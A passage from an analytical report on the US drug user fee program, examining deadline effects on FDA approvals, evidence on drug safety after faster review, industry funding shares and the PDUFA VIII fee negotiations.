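| Mathematical statistician | 14.1% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
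| Medical officer | 10.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 9.0% |
| Pharmacologist | 9.6% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Chemist | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

FDA officials blamed the staff losses on higher salaries in the drug industry, which wants people who know how reviews work. If they were right, losses would have been high even without deadlines. GAO also had no comparable figures from before the fee law, so its table cannot show that the program caused the losses. Reviewers did say the meeting goals were burdensome. Those in the centre for biologics spent about 12 days a year on training, although the agency recommended 20, and officials said staff skipped training to meet the deadlines.

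The FDA sped up drug review partly by taking staff and money from its other programs. Its total staff was about the same in 2001 as in 1992, but drug review had about 1,000 more people and the programs for food, medical devices and other products had about 1,000 fewer. The law required the FDA to keep up its non-fee spending on drug review or lose the fees. Congress also did not fund about $250 million in staff pay rises between 1994 and 2001. Managers covered both by cutting other programs, so an agency that hires reviewers with fees may still weaken the work that fees do not cover.

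### Approvals pile up before the goal date

The timing of approvals within a review gives better evidence about deadlines. Extra staff should speed up work throughout a review, but a deadline should matter most in the weeks just before it. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, looked for this pattern. For each month of a review, they estimated the approval hazard, the chance that a drug still awaiting approval at the start of the month is approved during it. They compared each month's hazard with the first month's, adjusting for differences between drugs.

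Before the fee law, a drug was about as likely to win approval in months 11 and 12 as in months 13 and 14. For standard drugs submitted between 1993 and 1997, when the goal was twelve months, the approval rate among drugs still under review rose sharply in months 11 and 12 and fell just after. Once the goal became ten months, the peak moved to months 9 and 10, when the rate was twelve times as high as just after the deadline. Priority drugs showed a similar pattern around their six-month goal.

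The FDA's busiest months for approvals shifted when the review goal did, which is strong evidence that the deadline itself changes when the agency acts. Having more reviewers might explain a general speed-up, but it cannot explain that shift. This does not show whether drugs approved in the rush before a deadline are less safe.

The reason for the drop after the deadline is less clear. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the agency has less reason to hurry once an application has missed its goal, since a review one day late counts the same as one a year late. But for most applications still unapproved at that point, the FDA met the deadline by declining them, and the company may need months to reply. That wait would produce the same drop even if reviewers worked just as hard on overdue files.

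A cluster of reviews finishing just before the deadline does not prove that the deadline saves time. Some of those reviews would otherwise have run past it, but others might have ended sooner if the reviewers had not used all the time they had. The median priority review rose from six months to eight after the clock changed, which suggests that reviewers often use the extra time. A goal date can therefore prolong some reviews as well as hurry others, and an agency that sets a generous one may work more slowly than it could.

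### On time, but not approved

A drug can take two years to win approval even if the FDA meets every deadline. Suppose the agency declines a standard drug with a new ingredient on its goal date, twelve months after submission. The company needs six months to answer the objections, and the FDA approves the drug on the next goal date, six months after that. Both decisions count as on time, though approval took 24 months. Berndt and colleagues found that it took 42 months for 90 per cent of the drugs in their data to win approval under PDUFA I, when the standard goal was twelve months, and 36 months under PDUFA II.

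The deadline may itself cause some of these extra cycles. GAO found that the FDA approved 54 per cent of standard applications in the first cycle in 1998 but only 37 per cent in 2001, as the ten-month goal came into force. Both the agency and the industry acknowledged that applications were going through more cycles so that the FDA could meet its goals. Reviewers who finished late in the cycle had little time to settle problems with the company, but they could meet the deadline by sending an "approvable" letter instead of making a final decision. Part of the delay thus moved from the first cycle, which the goal measured, to later ones.

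Other refusals had nothing to do with deadlines. Sometimes the FDA wanted a new trial or analysis. Some biotechnology companies could not show that they could consistently make the product they had tested in patients. According to the industry, factory problems still commonly delay approval. These delays would remain even if the FDA had unlimited staff, because reviewers cannot fix a faulty plant.

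For applications filed between fiscal 2015 and 2024, the FDA's first-cycle approval rate ranged from 69 to 89 per cent for priority drugs and from 50 to 68 per cent for standard ones. The preliminary rates for fiscal 2024 are 76 per cent for priority and 68 per cent for standard. The FDA doesn't make entirely clear whether these are shares of all applications or only of those it eventually approved, but they are probably shares of all applications. Declined drugs take a long time to come back, so if the FDA counted only approved drugs, almost all of those from a recent year would be first-cycle approvals and the rate would be close to 100 per cent. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2024* gave rates of 77 per cent for priority and 56 per cent for standard drugs filed in fiscal 2023, and those figures were the same a year later.

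These rates also explain why the median approval time is so close to the goal date. As long as more than half of the drugs approved in a year passed on the first cycle, the median drug is one of them, so the median is about the length of one review, however long the others waited. If first-cycle approvals fall below half, the median jumps. That is probably what happened in fiscal 2023, when the median for standard applications rose to 15 months after several years in which the FDA had approved only 50 to 55 per cent of them the first time. The average, or the time by which 90 per cent of drugs had won approval, would better show how long patients wait.

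If hurried reviews cause refusals, more time should reduce them. The 2012 changes partly tested this by giving reviewers more time and companies earlier warnings. Citeline's *PDUFA V 'Program' First-Cycle Approval Rates Significantly Higher For All Applications* reports that first-cycle approvals increased under the new arrangement. Because both changes came together, nobody can say which one helped. The standard rate later dropped from 67 per cent for drugs filed in fiscal 2019 to 50 per cent for those filed in 2020, although the review clock did not change. The pandemic, which made factory inspections difficult, is a likely reason.

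Repeat cycles also use up the capacity that the fees pay for. According to its latest report, the FDA received 129 original applications in fiscal 2024 and 53 resubmissions of applications it had already declined. Resubmissions therefore made up almost three in ten of these filings.

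## Did faster review make approved drugs less safe?

Faster review may have made new drugs slightly less safe, but the evidence is too weak to show by how much or to rule out no effect. The most alarming finding is that drugs approved just before a goal date are several times as likely to have safety problems. That finding depends on a small number of withdrawals, and critics, including an FDA economist, say it does not hold up in corrected data. A fair judgement also has to count the benefit to patients of getting useful drugs sooner.

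In principle, the fee law could have made approved drugs either more or less safe. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, describe a curve that relates the length of a review to the risk of approving a bad drug. A shorter review moves the agency along the curve towards more risk, because reviewers have less time to find problems. But the fees also paid for more reviewers, who can find more problems in the same time, and that lowers the risk for a review of any length. Companies also enrolled more patients in their trials in those years, which lowers the risk further.

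A review of trial data cannot find a reaction that no trial patient had, however long it takes. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people took it in trials. The chance that none of them had the reaction is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 per cent. More time helps when the file contains a faint signal that needs reanalysis, or when the label needs a clearer warning. It also lets evidence arrive from countries where the drug is already on sale.

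### Approvals just before the deadline

If deadlines make reviewers hurry, drugs approved just before a goal date, when approvals pile up, should have more safety problems afterwards. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they did. FDA officials, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, disputed the finding. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the idea on drugs from a longer period.

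The study covered 337 drugs with new active ingredients that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006. It compared the later histories of drugs that the FDA approved in the month of the deadline or the month before with those of drugs approved at any other time. The regressions controlled for the disease, the drug's priority, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's record of past approvals and the year of submission. The 95 per cent intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

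| Later event | Drugs in the sample | Ratio, near the deadline against other times | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 337 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning | 337 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Number of safety alerts | 247 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 337 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

A boxed warning is the most serious warning a US drug label can carry. Companies often discontinue a dosage form because it sells badly, so the last row is only an indirect sign of a safety problem. Except in the row for alerts, the figures are odds ratios, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For an event as rare as a withdrawal, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of chances.

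The intervals for withdrawals and boxed warnings are very wide. Because so few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, the withdrawal result fits a 50 per cent increase in the odds about as well as a thirtyfold one. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) lists only eight drugs with new ingredients that were approved between 1993 and 2000 and had left the market by the end of 2001. The approval times of three match the goals of the time: the antibiotic Raxar at 11.9 months, the cholesterol drug Baycol at 12.0 and the diabetes drug Rezulin at 6.0. The other five took between 7.4 and 27.7 months.

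With so few cases, small errors in the data can change the result a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 337 drugs won approval near the deadline, and that 8 of those and 4 of the other 237 later left the market. The odds ratio would be 5.1. If correcting two approval dates moved two of the eight withdrawn drugs out of the deadline group, the ratio would drop to 2.5.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the paper's data contain several clear errors and that its analysis omits obvious confounding variables. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they find that the link between deadlines and later safety events is neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has a stake in this result, so the comment deserves as much scrutiny as the paper it criticises. The lack of significance also doesn't show that deadlines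 have no effect, because with about a dozen withdrawals, a real doubling of the risk could easily go undetected.

Still, the 2012 regressions did not account for how many people took each drug or how long it had already been sold abroad, both of which affect how often a drug runs into safety problems. If companies prepare their most promising products more carefully, those drugs will tend to pass in one review cycle and be approved close to the goal date. They would later collect more warnings simply because more people take them.

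Carpenter and colleagues anticipated some of these doubts. They used two methods to match drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times, and estimated the effect again. The results varied a little, but in none of their checks did the drugs approved near the deadline have significantly fewer problems. Matching can only balance features in the data, though, so it does not help with wrong dates or missing variables. The dispute is about safety and does not affect the finding that approvals pile up before the goal date.

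The comparison group is another problem. Under the ten-month goal, the FDA approved none of the standard drugs in the 2012 data in the eighth month, and very few earlier. The standard drugs "approved at other times" were therefore mostly approved later, many after a second review cycle, when the company had answered the FDA's objections and often supplied more data. Those drugs could turn out safer even if the FDA had not rushed the drugs approved on time. But the FDA also tends to approve the strongest applications first, which should make the drugs approved on time look safer. It is unclear which effect is larger.

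The proposed explanation is plausible. Hurried labels could explain later boxed warnings, because a warning that should have been on the first label would have to be added afterwards. Reviewers usually settle the label's wording at the end of the review, just as the deadline arrives. In a 2003 survey by the Inspector General of the health department, FDA staff described a rush to finish labels and said they had too little time to consult outside experts. Drugs reviewed under deadlines went to an advisory committee of outside experts less often than drugs reviewed before there were deadlines. Drugs approved near the deadline also seemed to go to one less often than other drugs, but that difference was significant in only one of two models.

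Managers also have a reason to accept some rushed reviews, because a missed deadline is obvious immediately, while the harm from a poor decision may appear only years later, if at all.

To show how much harm might be involved, Carpenter and colleagues estimated that each safety withdrawal was associated with 29,741 additional reports of a death sent to the FDA between 1996 and 2006. That figure is hard to believe as a measure of one drug's effect. In the data that Grabowski and Wang took from the FDA's reporting systems, no drug had more than 279 reported deaths in any of its first three calendar years on the market. The two counts cover different periods and kinds of report, but a gap of about a hundredfold suggests that the larger one reflects something other than one drug's effect. Carpenter's team calls its estimate suggestive and does not claim that approvals near the deadline caused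 those deaths.

### Withdrawals and warnings before and after 1992

A simpler method is to compare drugs approved before the fee law with drugs approved after it. GAO counted 6 drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons among the 193 approved from 1985 to 1992 (3.10 per cent), and 9 among the 259 approved from 1993 to 2000 (3.47 per cent). The two rates are the same without Redux, an appetite suppressant included in the nine that, as GAO notes, was not a drug with a new ingredient and so did not belong in the count.

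GAO also divided the drugs into four-year groups and emphasized the rise in the last group in its summary. The counts below are calculated from its percentages and totals.

| Year of approval | Drugs approved | Later withdrawn | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 91 | 4 | 4.40% |
| 1989–1992 | 102 | 2 | 1.96% |
| 1993–1996 | 128 | 2 | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 | 131 | 7 | 5.34% |

The rate more than tripled between the last two groups, but it had been almost as high in the 1980s, before fees began. Chance could also explain much of the increase. If the nine withdrawals since 1993 had been spread at random among the 259 drugs, the earlier group would have had two or fewer about one time in ten. The FDA made the same objection to a draft of GAO's report. GAO agreed that small numbers could distort the rates, but stood by its analysis.

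The year of approval is also a poor guide to which rules the FDA reviewed a drug under. GAO counts Propulsid, a heartburn medicine, among the drugs approved after the fee law. The FDA approved it in 1993 after 23 months, so its maker must have applied before the law existed. Five of the seven withdrawn drugs in the last group were approved in 1997, and their approval times show that the companies filed all five before the 1997 renewal took effect that October, so the renewal's shorter review goal cannot explain the cluster.

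Berndt and colleagues also found that the share of new drugs withdrawn was the same before and after 1992. Grabowski and Wang report that the FDA and the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group, reached similar conclusions in 2005.

The largest before-and-after study, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014), found that drugs approved after the fee law more often received a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons. The rate was 26.7 per 100 drugs, compared with 21.2 per 100 for those approved before the law. Of the 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, 114 received at least one boxed warning and 32 left the market, according to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors.

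At most 19.5 per cent of the drugs had either event, which is lower than both rates, so the rates are probably estimates that adjust for the shorter time newer drugs have been on sale. By a rough calculation that assumes about half of the drugs were approved before the law, the 5.5-point difference is a little under twice its standard error, which is suggestive but could still be due to chance.

Half of all the boxed warnings in the study came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. A simple count would therefore understate the risk of recent drugs, which have had less time to receive warnings. Adjusting for follow-up time creates another problem, because the FDA's labelling practice changed over the same years. A drug approved in 1995 was 12 years old in 2007, when the agency gained its power to order label changes, while a drug approved in 1980 reached that age in 1992, under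 the old rules. If the FDA now adds warnings more readily, the newer drug will look riskier at the same age even if the two are equally dangerous.

The number of people exposed to new drugs also grew. US pharmacists filled 1.9 billion prescriptions in 1992 and 3.1 billion in 2001, according to GAO, so a rare side effect had more chances to appear. The United States was also the first market for 49 per cent of the drugs approved from 1996 to 1998, compared with about 8 per cent before the fee law. Many side effects had previously appeared first in patients abroad, which probably kept some dangerous drugs from ever reaching American pharmacies. Faster review removed part of that protection. This is a real disadvantage of speed for Americans, but some of the harm would have fallen on patients elsewhere if the FDA had been slower.

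Withdrawals are an imperfect measure of danger, because they also depend on what other treatments are available. Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. Raxar left the market after relatively few reports of harm, because doctors had other antibiotics to prescribe. Seldane, an allergy medicine, was dangerous when patients took it with drugs that its label warned against. Such harm comes partly from how people use a drug, and a longer review would not necessarily prevent it.

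Even critics of the fee program do not attribute the increase in warnings to money alone. Wolfe (2014), who co-wrote the 2014 study, founded the Health Research Group at Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that has long criticised the FDA. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a drug-safety publication, accepts that the program affected approvals but says the cause "goes beyond the massive drug industry funding itself" and includes the changes in law, regulation and attitude that came with the program. A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of all those changes together, so it cannot isolate the effect of deadlines.

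### Review time and reports of side effects

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at individual drugs and asking whether those with shorter reviews caused more harm. Grabowski and Wang did this for 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002. For each drug, they counted the serious side effects, including deaths, hospital stays and disabilities, that people reported to the FDA in the calendar year of its launch and the next two years. The 823 yearly observations averaged 60 serious reports each, but a few drugs had very many, and the median was 19.

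Their regression allows for how much of each drug people bought, its therapeutic class, its patients' age and sex, whether it had priority, whether it was a biologic, and whether its first label carried a boxed warning. It also allows for how long the drug had been on sale abroad. Review time enters as a logarithm, so the expected number of reports is proportional to

(review time)^b

where b is the coefficient. For serious reactions b was −0.08, so halving the review time multiplies the expected number of reports by 0.5^(−0.08), or 1.06. The other rows below use the published coefficients in the same way.

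| Reports of | Change if review time halves | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All serious reactions | +6% | −6% to +19% |
| Hospital stays | +7% | −5% to +21% |
| Deaths | +9% | −9% to +30% |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Among drugs submitted after the fee law took effect, the estimated effect of halving the review time was about 1 per cent fewer serious reports, with an interval from −17 to +18 per cent. Grabowski and Wang also tried a model in which each month of review has the same effect. Its only significant result was for deaths, where a review one year shorter went with 1.2 more reports a year. That result disappeared among drugs submitted under the fee law, and they suspect that a few unusual drugs produced it.

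Other features of a drug mattered far more than its review time. Priority drugs had about 2.6 times as many reports of serious reactions as otherwise similar standard drugs, and biologics had about 3.5 times as many. A drug that had been on sale abroad for a year had about 20 fewer such reports a year than one launched first in the United States. The data are rough, since doctors report only some reactions and often cannot be sure the drug caused them. They may also report more often on drugs that are new and interesting.

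The economist Mary Olson reached the opposite conclusion. In *Pharmaceutical Policy Change and the Safety of New Drugs* (2002), she used the same kind of reports for drugs approved between 1990 and 1995 and found more serious reactions among those reviewed faster. *The risk we bear* (2008) extended the analysis to drugs approved up to 2001 and found the same link. Her later estimates include an 11 per cent increase in reported deaths. She also found that, after she accounted for review speed, it made little difference whether a drug had come in under the fee program.

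Grabowski and Wang think their results differ from those in Olson's earlier papers mainly because they allowed for foreign launches and for boxed warnings on the first label. But Olson's 2008 study allowed for both and still found that faster review was associated with more harm, so these factors can't fully explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the samples cover different drugs. Olson included drugs approved in 1990 and 1991, all of which companies had submitted before the fee law. Grabowski and Wang started in 1992, so only 18 per cent of their observations come from drugs submitted before the law. If the link comes mostly from comparing slow reviews under the old system with fast ones under the new, it would be stronger in Olson's data.

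Only one of the two results was reported as statistically significant, but both are consistent with a small increase in harm. An 11 per cent increase in deaths lies well inside the interval that Grabowski and Wang's figures imply for halving review time.

Grabowski and Wang's method could also hide a real effect. They hold constant how long a drug has been on sale abroad, but faster FDA review is one reason American launches moved ahead of foreign ones. If faster review does harm by reducing the evidence available from foreign patients, their regression attributes that harm to launch timing instead of review speed. The total effect of faster review may therefore be larger than their estimate.

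Reviewers also spend longer on drugs that worry them, so the drugs with long reviews are more dangerous, which makes short reviews look safe by comparison. Grabowski and Wang saw a hint of this among priority drugs reviewed under the fee law, where longer reviews went with more reported deaths. The pattern disappeared when they removed eight unusual drugs, including Mifeprex, an abortion drug that the FDA took 54 months to approve amid political controversy.

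### Is the problem speed or the deadline?

If risk depends on how long reviewers have a drug, a five-month review should be riskier than a nine-month one, whatever the goal date. If the deadline itself does harm, a review that ends just before its goal date should be riskier than one of the same length with no goal date. Regressions on review time cannot separate these explanations, because after 1992 most short reviews also ended near a deadline.

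Two comparisons by Carpenter's team come closer to isolating the deadline's effect. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* found that drugs approved just before the deadline had different safety records from those approved after it or very early. If only speed mattered, the very early approvals should have had the worst records. The 2012 study also compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved in the same months of review before the fee law, when the FDA faced no such penalty for lateness. The results agreed with the main finding.

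These comparisons are the best evidence that deadlines do harm beyond the effect of faster review, but they share the data problems that Schick and colleagues describe. Drugs approved very early are also unusual, and the comparison with the years before the law is again affected by changes in labelling and exposure. Olson's finding that the fee program added little risk once she had allowed for speed is evidence against such harm. Across these studies, the evidence that deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs is much stronger than the evidence that they make approved drugs more dangerous.

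If hurry at the end of a review is the problem, the FDA can start work on labels earlier, consult outside experts sooner or extend a goal date when it finds a problem late, and still review most drugs quickly. If too little total time is the problem, patients must wait longer or the agency must hire more reviewers. The 2012 renewal did some of both by lengthening the review clock and starting talks with companies earlier. The FDA approved all the drugs in these studies by 2009, so the results reflect a shorter clock than the one it uses now.

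### Earlier access against added harm

Even if faster review did make drugs somewhat riskier, patients could have been better off overall. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) tried to compare the benefits of speed with the added risk in the same terms. They counted the gain from earlier approval as added surplus, meaning companies' extra profit from selling sooner and the value consumers get from a drug beyond what they pay for it. They estimated that the fee program raised companies' surplus by about $11 billion to $13 billion and consumers' surplus by $5 billion to $19 billion, for a combined gain of $18 billion to $31 billion.

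They also converted the $18 billion to $31 billion into 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, valuing each year of life at $100,000, as economists often do.

Grabowski and Wang's data allow a rough estimate of the harm. The data include 678 yearly observations of drugs submitted under the fee law, with an average of about 10 reported deaths each, or roughly 6,800 deaths. If halving the review time raised that number by 9 per cent, the study's central estimate, faster review accounts for about 540 of them. If doctors report one such death in ten and each person who died lost ten years of life, the loss is about 54,000 life-years. The loss rises to about 155,000 life-years at the top of the interval, where halving the review time raises deaths by 30 per cent, while at the bottom faster review reduces deaths.

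On these figures the program did more good than harm, but the answer depends on several assumptions:

- **Companies' profits.** They make up 40 per cent or more of the combined gain. Someone who cares only about patients would count the consumers' share, worth 50,000 to 190,000 life-years. The central estimate of harm is about equal to the bottom of that range.
- **Pricing power.** Consumers gain least if a patent lets a company charge nearly as much as people are willing to pay. This assumption accounts for the nearly fourfold range in the consumers' share.
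- **What sales reveal.** The method values a drug by the demand for it. Patients and doctors can misjudge a new drug, and insurance often hides its price from them, so heavy early sales do not prove a large benefit to health.
- **Unreported deaths.** If doctors report one death in twenty instead of one in ten, the estimate of harm doubles. If the drug did not cause many of the reported deaths, it shrinks.
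- **The law's share of the speed-up.** If approval times would mostly have fallen without the fee program, both the gain and the harm from the program are smaller.

These totals also obscure large differences between drugs. Approving the first effective treatment for a fatal disease six months sooner can save many lives, and patients may reasonably accept more risk to get it. Doing the same for a fifth similar painkiller saves few lives, if any, but still exposes people to unknown side effects sooner. The Hospitalist reports that very few of the 32 withdrawn drugs in the 2014 study had clearly unique benefits when the FDA approved them, though all had unique risks. Patients would therefore lose least from extra review time for standard drugs, which add little to existing treatments.

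## Did industry money capture the agency?

Drug companies now pay about three quarters of the cost of FDA drug review, and the fee negotiations give them far more say than patients in how the agency organises that work. There is much less evidence that the money leads the FDA to approve drugs it would otherwise decline. Regulatory capture means that an agency's decisions consistently favour the interests of the industry it regulates over those of the public. A single bad approval or a friendly relationship with industry is not enough to establish it.

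Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, and the historian David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that decisions moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move. Critics of the FDA can often show that its practice has shifted in the industry's favour. It is harder to show that fees caused the shift, because Congress, patients and doctors have often wanted the same changes.

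### How fees could bend a decision

| Route | What might happen | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the money | Officials avoid upsetting the companies whose fees pay their staff | Agencies that rely more on fees approve weaker drugs |
| A seat when goals are set | Companies bargain for goals that suit them | The goals favour companies where patients want something else |
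| Deadline pressure | Reviewers with doubts approve a drug because time has run out | Drugs approved near the goal date have weaker evidence or do more harm |
| Jobs in industry | Reviewers go easy on a possible employer | Reviewers who later join a company had been lenient with its drugs |

Taxpayer funding would remove only some of these problems. A publicly funded agency could still promise to meet review deadlines, and its reviewers could still leave for better salaries at drug companies.

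### The industry's share of the cost

Fees covered 7 per cent of the cost of the drug review program in fiscal 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). GAO's spending figures imply about 36 per cent by 1997. The share was 77 per cent in fiscal 2025 ($1.36 billion of $1.76 billion), according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, and it has stayed between 74 and 78 per cent since 2021.

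Public funding for drug review has not shrunk. The FDA spent $399 million of public money on it in fiscal 2025, 39 per cent above the legal minimum. But spending from industry fees has grown more than eightfold since 1997 after inflation, so companies paid for about nine tenths of the program's growth. Without the fees, the remaining money would support roughly 1,200 of the program's 5,153 full-time posts, assuming the same split between pay and other costs.

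The FDA therefore needs the industry's support at each renewal. It depends much less on any one company, because it pools the fees, which it describes as "not a fee for service."

Other regulators rely on fees even more. Demasi (2022), a journalist writing in the medical journal BMJ, compared the share of budget that six of them get from industry:

| Regulator | Share from industry |
|---|---|
| Australia (TGA) | 96% |
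| European Union (EMA) | 89% |
| United Kingdom (MHRA) | 86% |
| Japan (PMDA) | 85% |
| United States (FDA) | 65% |
| Canada (Health Canada) | 50.5% |

The American figure of 65 per cent appears to cover everything the FDA does to regulate human drugs, since Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, gives the same share for that work. For the whole agency, which also regulates food, the share was about 46 per cent in 2023. The EMA mostly assesses medicines, so the closest American comparison is probably the 77 per cent for the drug review program. The EMA's share was only 20 per cent in 1995, according to The BMJ's *Are drug regulators sufficiently independent from the companies they regulate?*, so Europe moved in the same direction as the United States.

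If dependence on fees were enough to make an agency lenient, Australia's regulator should be among the most lenient. It approved more than nine in ten applications in 2020–21, according to Scimex's *Are drug regulators too cosy with the companies they regulate?* The regulator firmly denies that its funding affects its decisions, but Lab Manager quotes the sociologist Donald Light calling this way of funding a regulator "a prime example of institutional corruption". A high approval rate is weak evidence of such corruption, because companies often apply in Australia after a larger agency has already approved the drug, and they can withdraw an application that looks likely to fail.

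Demasi also asked which regulators routinely receive data on individual patients, which reviewers need to redo a company's analysis. Only the FDA and Japan's agency do. Canada's regulator, which depends least on fees, does not. So among these six agencies, the share of industry money does not correspond to how closely an agency can check a company's claims, though six countries with different laws and histories are not enough to settle the question.

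### Who negotiates the goals

The FDA and the industry negotiated PDUFA VIII from 4 November 2025 to May 2026. They held 127 sessions (Orelli 2026, in *BIO 2026*), more than four a week. Three trade associations represented the companies, and their teams included executives from Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Amgen.

Patient and consumer groups had seven consultation meetings with the FDA over the same months. That was about the legal minimum of one a month while the talks last. By 9 January 2026, the FDA's own list already included 57 meetings with industry and three with these groups.

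The number of sessions exaggerates the difference a little, because the industry talks ran in six groups at once, some of them on narrow matters such as factory inspections. But companies made proposals, responded to the FDA's and revised the text of the commitment letter, while the patient and consumer groups mostly heard presentations and commented on them. At these groups' sixth meeting, in April, some participants feared that the emphasis on speed would overshadow safety, according to the minutes from the FDA (2026). Several objected that independent researchers could not attend meetings between the FDA and industry about Sentinel, the agency's system for monitoring drugs on the market. The seventh meeting lasted 30 minutes, and FDA staff used it to confirm that the negotiations were over.

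Taking part in the negotiations matters because Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. Patient and consumer groups can still lobby Congress or comment on the published letter, and the FDA held a public meeting on it in September. The agenda listed two of the industry's negotiators alongside FDA officials to present the proposals that the industry and the agency had written together.

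The goals do reflect who negotiated them. They mostly measure how quickly the FDA acts on applications, answers questions and holds meetings. At the April meeting, participants repeated a complaint that nothing in the agreement would measure whether the fees produce "faster, safer drugs for patients". This is fair evidence that industry influences what the agency counts as success, but weaker evidence about the drugs themselves, since the letter does not lower the proof a company must supply.

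The industry also lost some arguments. RAPS reported that it wanted the FDA to keep a smaller reserve of unspent fees, enough for 9 to 11 weeks of spending, and that the agency refused because a shortfall in fees could coincide with a government shutdown. But industry negotiators also asked the FDA to explain why its payroll had risen in a year of mass departures, according to RAPS. A regulated industry rarely gets to question its regulator's accounts so closely, though here it was trying to make sure the agency spent the money on reviewers.

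BIO (2026), one of the trade associations, says that user fees do not change safety standards or force the FDA to take shortcuts. That is true of the fees and the letter. But the FDA needs the renewal so badly that Congress treats it as a must-pass bill, and members attach other changes to it. The 1997 renewal included a provision that lets the FDA accept one good trial plus confirming evidence as proof that a drug works, where it had usually expected two trials. The 2012 renewal created a new fast track called breakthrough therapy. Renewals thus give companies a regular chance to seek easier rules. Others can also use renewals to seek changes, as in 2007, when the FDA gained new safety powers.

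### How a charge on foreign trials became a discount

During the PDUFA VIII talks, the government tried to use the fees to bring clinical trials back to the United States. Companies had been moving much of their phase 1 testing abroad to save time and money. At the opening public meeting in July 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said he wanted lower fees (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). A few months later, he suggested that companies with phase 1 trials outside the United States should perhaps pay more (BioSpace, *Makary Eyes ‘America-First’ User Fee Structure as Renewal Negotiations Approach*).

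According to minutes published by the FDA (2025), the agency proposed to the industry on 6 November that companies running their phase 1 trials in the United States pay a smaller application fee. Other companies would pay more, and would owe annual fees from the time they asked the FDA for permission to begin trials. Under the existing rules, a company owes no PDUFA fee for a drug until it applies for approval, by which time most of the drugs that fail have been dropped. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) put the penalty at $10 million, though the minutes give no amount.

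The companies said they shared the goal but doubted that user fees were the right tool. They argued that incentives work better than penalties and that the plan might drive even more trials abroad, according to the FDA's minutes for January. They reminded the agency that a 2018 Senate report had criticized fee negotiators for writing policy and presuming that Congress would adopt it. FDA officials denied that the charge was a tax on early research. By the end of the month, the two sides agreed they had reached an impasse over charging fees before a company applies for approval, the FDA recorded.

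In late February the industry offered a compromise. A company with a qualifying US trial would pay half the application fee, and nobody would pay extra. The industry also asked the FDA to discuss faster review of requests to start trials. On 5 March the FDA accepted the discount, worth about $2 million, and dropped the $10 million penalty proposed four months earlier. It refused to negotiate over trial requests.

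The discount will probably change few decisions. Jeremy Levin, who runs the drug company Ovid Therapeutics, pointed out in an article for BioSpace that a company receives it when it applies for approval, years after choosing where to run its first trial. About one drug in ten that enters human trials wins approval, so at the time of that choice the $2.3 million discount is worth only about $230,000 on average, before allowing for the delay. A charge that began with the first trial would have influenced the choice much more.

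The episode shows that drug companies can defeat a proposal from the White House's own agenda when it would cost them money. But it is poor evidence of capture, which requires the public to lose, because the plan they defeated was industrial policy and patients might have gained nothing from it. Besides defending the review budget, the companies tried to obtain faster clearance for trials in the same negotiations. American Action Forum complains that the discount puts industrial policy into a law meant to fund drug review. Congress may still remove the discount. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump administration puts "America First" twist on drug reviews* (2026) expects the core agreement to survive largely intact but considers the "America First" provisions less certain.

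### What critics and FDA scientists report

Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim, who study drug regulation at Harvard Medical School, make the fullest case that drug approval has become easier. In *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (2020), they found that the share of new drugs with at least two pivotal trials, the main studies meant to prove that a drug works, fell from 81 per cent in 1995–97 to 53 per cent in 2015–17. The FDA also relied more on surrogate measures, such as a shrinking tumour or a lower level of a substance in the blood, instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer or felt better. Over the same decades, fees became the main source of funding for drug review.

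These trends fit capture, but they have other likely causes. The same researchers report that drugs for rare diseases rose from 18 per cent of approvals in 1984–95 to 41 per cent in 2008–18. It is hard to find enough patients with a rare disease for two large trials. Congress also told the FDA in 1997 that one trial could be enough. Companies usually pay no application fee for rare-disease drugs, so if they were buying leniency with their fees, it would be odd for so much of it to go to these drugs.

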